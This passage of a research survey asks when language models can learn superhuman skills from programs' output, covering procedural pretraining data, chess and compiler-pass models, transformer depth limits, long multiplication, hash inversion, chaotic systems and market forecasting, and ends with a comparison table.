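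Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) starts with random noise, which contains nothing to learn. Passing the noise through a randomly chosen computation makes it more useful as training data, and further computations can make it more useful still under carefully controlled conditions.

Drawing programs at random is slow, however, because few print anything useful. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), one network learns to write programs and a second learns to predict their output. Cowsik and colleagues rewarded the first network for programs whose output moved the second network's weights in a similar direction to its recent updates. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by inserting random bytes.

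The second network got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music as the researchers used more computation. It never trained on any of these, though the researchers used its loss on text and DNA to choose settings. Programs drawn at random led to much slower improvement. Sequences from random grammars helped a lot with text and similar data, but less consistently with other kinds.

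These studies agree that useful data follows a rule the network can discover with some effort. Noise doesn't help, and sequences that are too easy help little. The studies also mostly agree that the best data depends on what the network will learn next. They disagree about copying. It didn't lower the loss for Hu and colleagues, but Jiang and colleagues found it useful in a particular part of the network.

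### Where the benefit is stored

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and MLP layers process the information at each position separately. After training a network on procedural data, Jiang and colleagues kept the weights of one kind of layer and reset the rest to random values.

Networks first trained on copying scored 18.8 percent on recall when they kept all their weights, but 99.0 percent when they kept only the weights in their attention layers. Copying had evidently taught these layers to find earlier symbols, while the other layers had learned something that interfered with recall. Hu and colleagues kept all the weights, which may be why copying didn't help in their tests.

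Keeping the attention layers gave the largest benefit for pure code. Keeping the MLP layers was better for ordinary text, and let a model match the original loss with only 42 percent of the web text. Keeping both worked best for data that mixed language with code or mathematics. Jiang and colleagues also combined attention layers from a network trained to remove duplicates with MLP layers from one trained on the cellular automaton. The combination averaged 89.3 percent on four small tasks, compared with 57.4 percent without procedural data.

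Lee and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary text. Most of the benefit from their automata came from the attention layers, and keeping the MLP layers made the model worse at web text. The two groups used different procedural data, which might explain the conflicting results, but neither tested this.

Hu and colleagues identified the half of the model's attention heads, the separate units within its attention layers, that mattered most for predicting brackets. After training the model on web text, they switched off the other half. The model predicted text and judged grammar better than when they kept a random half instead, so in learning language it had reused the heads that had learned brackets.

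### Does learning chess help with anything else?

Learning a domain skill such as chess could also improve a model's reasoning, or it could displace some of its language ability. *ChessArena* comes closest to a controlled test of this for chess. It describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a general model from Alibaba, on chess and then training it with reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than the original on tests of programming, competition mathematics and logic puzzles, and about as well on others. Including some chess in the reinforcement learning raised the programming score.

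These results don't show that chess skill itself transfers. The training text included written reasoning, so the model may have benefited from practice at reasoning step by step. It also remained weak at chess, solving 10.5 percent of a set of puzzles, while the amateur-level program Maia-1100 solved 74.6 percent. There seems to be no controlled test of a general language model that has learned superhuman chess from an engine.

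The best evidence on whether this training harms other skills comes from the Go models of Ma and colleagues, whose mathematics and science scores barely changed after fine-tuning. The worked reasoning in their fine-tuning mixture probably protected those skills, so a model fine-tuned only on an engine's moves could lose much more.

A model can play chess well without reasoning soundly about it. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, fine-tuning a model to name the best move led to the strongest play, but after reinforcement learning the model's written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that general models play much worse in positions unlike those they have probably seen in training. The positions also differed in other ways, so unfamiliarity may not be the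 only cause. Still, a skill that extends poorly to unusual chess positions is unlikely to help much with law or medicine.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) say in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that fine-tuning language models on chess has produced only modest playing strength, so Queen relies on an attached chess network. In the first stage of training, they changed only the layers connecting the two networks and the representations of new chess tokens, and left both original networks unchanged.

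### Why faster learning isn't superhuman skill

The general operations a model learns from procedural data, such as looking up an earlier symbol or working out a rule from examples, transfer to other domains. They help the model learn from other data, but they contain no knowledge of any subject. A network that has learned to match brackets still has to learn chess from chess games, and it can't gain a chess engine's skill by training on the output of a program that doesn't play chess.

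The gains are also far too small for a comparison with people to be interesting. Anyone with the list of 30 markers in front of them could find the right value. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on cellular automata raised the share of school mathematics problems that a model solved within 32 attempts from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. Matching a loss with 55 percent of the text is like having 1.8 times as much text to train on, which is useful to a developer but doesn't put the model ahead of any person.

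Training on procedural data might still make it easier for a model to learn a superhuman skill from another program. Zhang and colleagues took networks trained on automata and trained only new input and output layers to predict chess moves. These networks did better than a frozen network with random weights. The moves came from human games, though, and none of these studies repeated the test with a chess engine's moves.

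## Which domains are open to this, and which are not?

The cases so far suggest five conditions for a language model to learn a superhuman skill from a program's output. The data must contain better answers than people can give, either because the program is better than they are or because researchers built each problem from its answer. The text must include the input that determines each answer. The network must be able to do the calculation or approximate it well enough. There must be many varied examples, and a prompt must be able to indicate which source the model should predict.

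If the program is worse than experts, a model that copies it will usually be worse too, as BERT was when it learned from a program for labelling X-ray reports. A model that has learned from both engines and amateurs will tend to play like an amateur if the prompt doesn't identify the source. Research on compilers shows that a model can also fall short when the input is incomplete, the examples are too few or the calculation is too hard.

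### Learning from a compiler

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. It can also run optimisation passes, each of which rewrites the code in a particular way, such as by deleting a calculation whose result is never needed. The best choice and order of passes vary from program to program. LLVM, a widely used compiler, has a standard setting, -Oz, for making programs small. A search program can often find a better list of passes than -Oz uses by compiling the same code thousands of times, which nobody would do by hand.

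In *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Meta to predict the result of such a search. The model learned from scratch on a million short pieces of code, each paired with the best list the search had found after compiling that piece about 37,000 times on average. On 100,000 new pieces, the search's lists left 5.03 percent fewer instructions than -Oz did and the model's lists left 3.01 percent fewer, so the model achieved 60 percent of the search's gain without compiling anything to test its choices. In 710 cases the model's list was better than the search's, usually by a small amount.

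A later version started from Code Llama, Meta's language model for programming. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) reports that this version made programs 5.12 percent smaller than -Oz did, while the search made them 6.63 percent smaller. That is 77 percent of the search's gain, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 60 percent because the two studies measured size differently. The search behind the new training data used over 21,000 days of processor time.

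Code Llama's earlier training contributed little to this result. A network of the same size that learned only from the search results recovered 72 percent of the gain. The compiler training also damaged other skills. On a standard Python programming test, the larger of the two new models solved 25.6 percent of problems at the first attempt, against 36.0 percent for the Code Llama model it started from.

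General models seem to have learned little of this skill from their ordinary training data. GPT-4 Turbo improved on -Oz for 13 of 2,398 test files, while the larger of Meta's models improved on it for 1,466. The best general model in *Behavioral Embeddings of Programs* (2025) picked the best single pass 35.5 percent of the time, less often than a simple hand-designed method. None of these studies tested people, but an unaided programmer would probably find the task very difficult.

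One LLVM pass renames variables using a hash of the module's name. The 2023 model's prompts left that name out, so the model invented a hash, and more training could not have corrected this. With half as many training examples, the model's gain on a smaller test fell from 4.95 to 3.91 percent. When the model wrote the optimised code itself, its text matched the compiler's exactly in 68.4 percent of cases, but it made arithmetic mistakes. In one example, it got the last eight binary digits of a 19-digit number wrong, a calculation the compiler does exactly.

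Models that beat the compiler tend to learn from measurements as well as examples. *SuperCoder* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct and fast code. Its programs passed the tests 95.0 percent of the time and ran 1.46 times as fast on average as code already optimised by gcc, another common compiler. *Compiler-R1* (2025) lets a model measure its own list of passes and call a search program if the list doesn't beat -Oz. Large programs remain difficult, according to a comparison cited in the survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026).

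### How much fits into a forward pass

A model can choose a good list of compiler passes by recognising familiar kinds of code, much as chess networks replace part of an engine's search with pattern recognition. Exact calculations are harder to replace because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a lot of work in parallel, but a step that depends on an earlier result must happen in a later layer.

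Suppose the task is to start with 3, then repeatedly square the number and keep the remainder after dividing by 77. The sequence continues 9, 4, 16, 25. Each number depends on the one before it, and nobody knows a general shortcut when the divisor is hard to factor. A thousand steps won't fit into a single forward pass through 32 layers. But if the model writes down each result, it makes a new pass through all the layers for every token and can use the numbers already written.

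*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers on repeated squaring and similar tasks. Networks with only a few layers succeeded when they wrote out intermediate steps, but networks that didn't write steps needed many layers or failed. The paper also proved that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit of T simple logic gates can.

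Theory also sets limits on a transformer that answers directly. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do the same work as such a transformer if the transformer's numbers have limited precision. Researchers widely believe that such circuits can't solve many problems that require long chains of steps, but most of these limits depend on unproven conjectures. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves without a conjecture that, for long inputs, a transformer can't apply as many functions in sequence as it has layers, unless its other dimensions grow with the input. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) counts some physical simulations among the problems that need many sequential steps.

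These limits apply to inputs of unlimited length, and some problems have shortcuts. A model can combine eight moves of a puzzle in pairs, then combine the pairs, and finally the two halves, which takes three rounds instead of seven. Doubling the number of moves adds only one round. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses constructions of this kind to calculate that 32 layers are enough to tell whether two points are connected in a network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limit rises to about 2.1 billion points. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

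In practice, models start to fail much sooner as chains get longer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 test of Codex, an OpenAI programming model, in which each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. If each extra operation halves the success rate, a model that solves 64 percent of problems with one operation will solve 2 percent of those with six.

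### Multiplying long numbers

Multiplication shows the difference between what a network can represent and what it learns. Number the digits of two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on, and b₀, b₁ and so on. The digit cₖ of the product and the carry rₖ are then

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

where sₖ is the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 47 × 86, the first column is 7 × 6 = 42, so the model writes 2 and carries 4. The second is 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 84, which gives 4 and carries 8. The third is 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, and the answer is 4042.

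The last digit of a product depends on only one pair of digits, one from each factor. When both factors have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten such pairs, including those that affect it only through the carry. With 20-digit factors, the twentieth digit from the right depends on 210 pairs. The middle digits therefore get much harder to compute as the numbers get longer.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. When they trained it to give the answer directly, it got about 81 percent of the digits right but only about 1 percent of the whole answers. It learned the digits near the two ends of the product but never learned the four in the middle. A 12-layer network did no better. They cite an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that reached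 95 percent accuracy, so a much larger network can learn most of the task.

A program can easily print its intermediate results along with the answer. For 12 × 34, the training text can include 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360 and the running total of 408. Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer network on text with such steps, then removed a few of them at each stage until only the question and answer remained. This network solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps. Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers, but training without the steps didn't find the solution.

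Bai and colleagues also worked out how the successful network operates. Its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer collects the results needed for each column. The network that learned only from answers lacked this structure. The researchers then trained another network to predict each column's total, including the carry, as well as the answer. This network reached 99 percent accuracy without seeing written steps.

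*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang et al., 2025) points out that the theory of fixed depth doesn't rule out multiplication, because a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do it. The paper attributes the difficulty to the middle digits of the product, which can change when almost any digit of the factors changes. A network that computes such a digit directly needs very precise weights, which training rarely finds. In experiments with binary numbers of up to 16 digits, small transformers failed to generalise when they answered directly but succeeded at every length when they wrote out the steps.

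Amiri and colleagues also proved that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the number of digits. The proof applies to a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only one position at a time. If real transformers behave similarly, gradually removing the steps will work for short numbers but not for arbitrarily long ones.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication seems hard only because researchers write the numbers in a line and use networks of fixed depth. Wei placed the products of individual binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. The network trained on numbers of up to 6 bits and made no errors in tests with 4,096-bit numbers. Transformers given the same grid failed on numbers longer than those in training.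 The result supports the view that the form of the data matters, but the grid already contains the products of the digits, and the network still had to work serially, taking 4,106 steps to multiply the longest numbers.

### Hashes, chaos and market prices

Recovering a password from its hash meets every condition except the one about computation. Backward generation can supply any number of correct examples, since a program can choose passwords and hash them. But designers of hash functions try to leave no easy part that a network could learn first, comparable to the easy digits in multiplication. Changing one letter of the password should change about half the bits of the hash, so the hash of a nearly correct guess should be no closer to the target than the hash of any other wrong guess.

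*Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, a small experiment from 2019, tested neural networks on SHA-1, an older hash function that mixes its input in 80 rounds. The networks could sometimes recover the input after one round, but they got at least ten bits wrong after two, and with further rounds they got more bits wrong than right. This doesn't prove that no network could do better, but a practical way to reverse all 80 rounds would be a major discovery in cryptography.

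In a chaotic system, the calculation may be easy, but the text can't record the input precisely enough. A small error grows roughly as

error after time t ≈ initial error × e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling* (2021) describes as the rate at which two nearly identical starting points separate. The time 1/λ is called the Lyapunov time, and the error grows about 2.7 times larger in each one. If a simulator's log gives the starting state to one part in a million, the error becomes as large as the state itself after about 14 Lyapunov times. Another decimal place adds only 2.3 more.

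The best methods in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) forecast 135 chaotic systems for about 14 Lyapunov times on average, far beyond what anyone could do by eye. But a model given only rounded numbers can't reproduce the simulator's results exactly, as the simulator itself can from the full-precision state. *ChaosNexus* (2025) describes DynaMix, a model trained to preserve long-term statistics, such as how often the system visits each kind of state.

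Market price forecasting has neither a source of superhuman answers nor an input that determines the output. No known program forecasts prices reliably enough to provide good examples. If a pattern in past prices showed that a share would rise tomorrow, traders would buy it today and the price would rise at once, leaving mostly noise. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) found that general forecasting models only occasionally, and only slightly, outperformed a random walk, which assumes that price changes are unpredictable.

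Models may also forecast movements when there is nothing to predict. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) found that models forecast price changes about as large on artificial data without a signal as on real data. When the researchers added a strong pattern to the data, the models recovered only part of it over 5 minutes and did worse over 30 minutes. The usual measures can hide this weakness. If a price moves from 100 to 101, a forecast of no change is only about 1 percent off but useless to a trader. The study covered one kind of market and no fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that every financial quantity is unpredictable.

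### The domains compared

The table applies the five conditions to the main domains. "Partly" means that a condition holds only for some versions of the task.

| Domain | Answers beyond people? | Input recorded? | Calculation fits? | Many varied examples? | Source clear from prompt? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only with labels or other clues | Strong for specialised networks, weak for general models |
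| Integrals and Lyapunov functions | Yes, by construction | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Good against programs, weak against experts |
| Predicting values in tables | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong against programs, no direct test against people |
| Proposing stable crystals | Probably | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Moderate, with no laboratory test or human comparison |
| Choosing compiler passes | Probably | Yes, if the prompt is complete | Partly | Yes, at high cost | Yes | Good for specialised models, no human comparison |
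| Multiplying long numbers | Yes | Yes | With written steps | Yes | Yes | Strong for small networks |
| Reversing hashes | Yes, by construction | Yes | No known method | Yes | Yes | Small experiments, supported by the lack of a practical attack |
| Chaotic systems far ahead | Yes | Not precisely enough | Only with many steps | Yes | Yes | Strong, because the limit follows from how errors grow |
| Market prices | No | No | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Moderate, from tests of a few models and markets |
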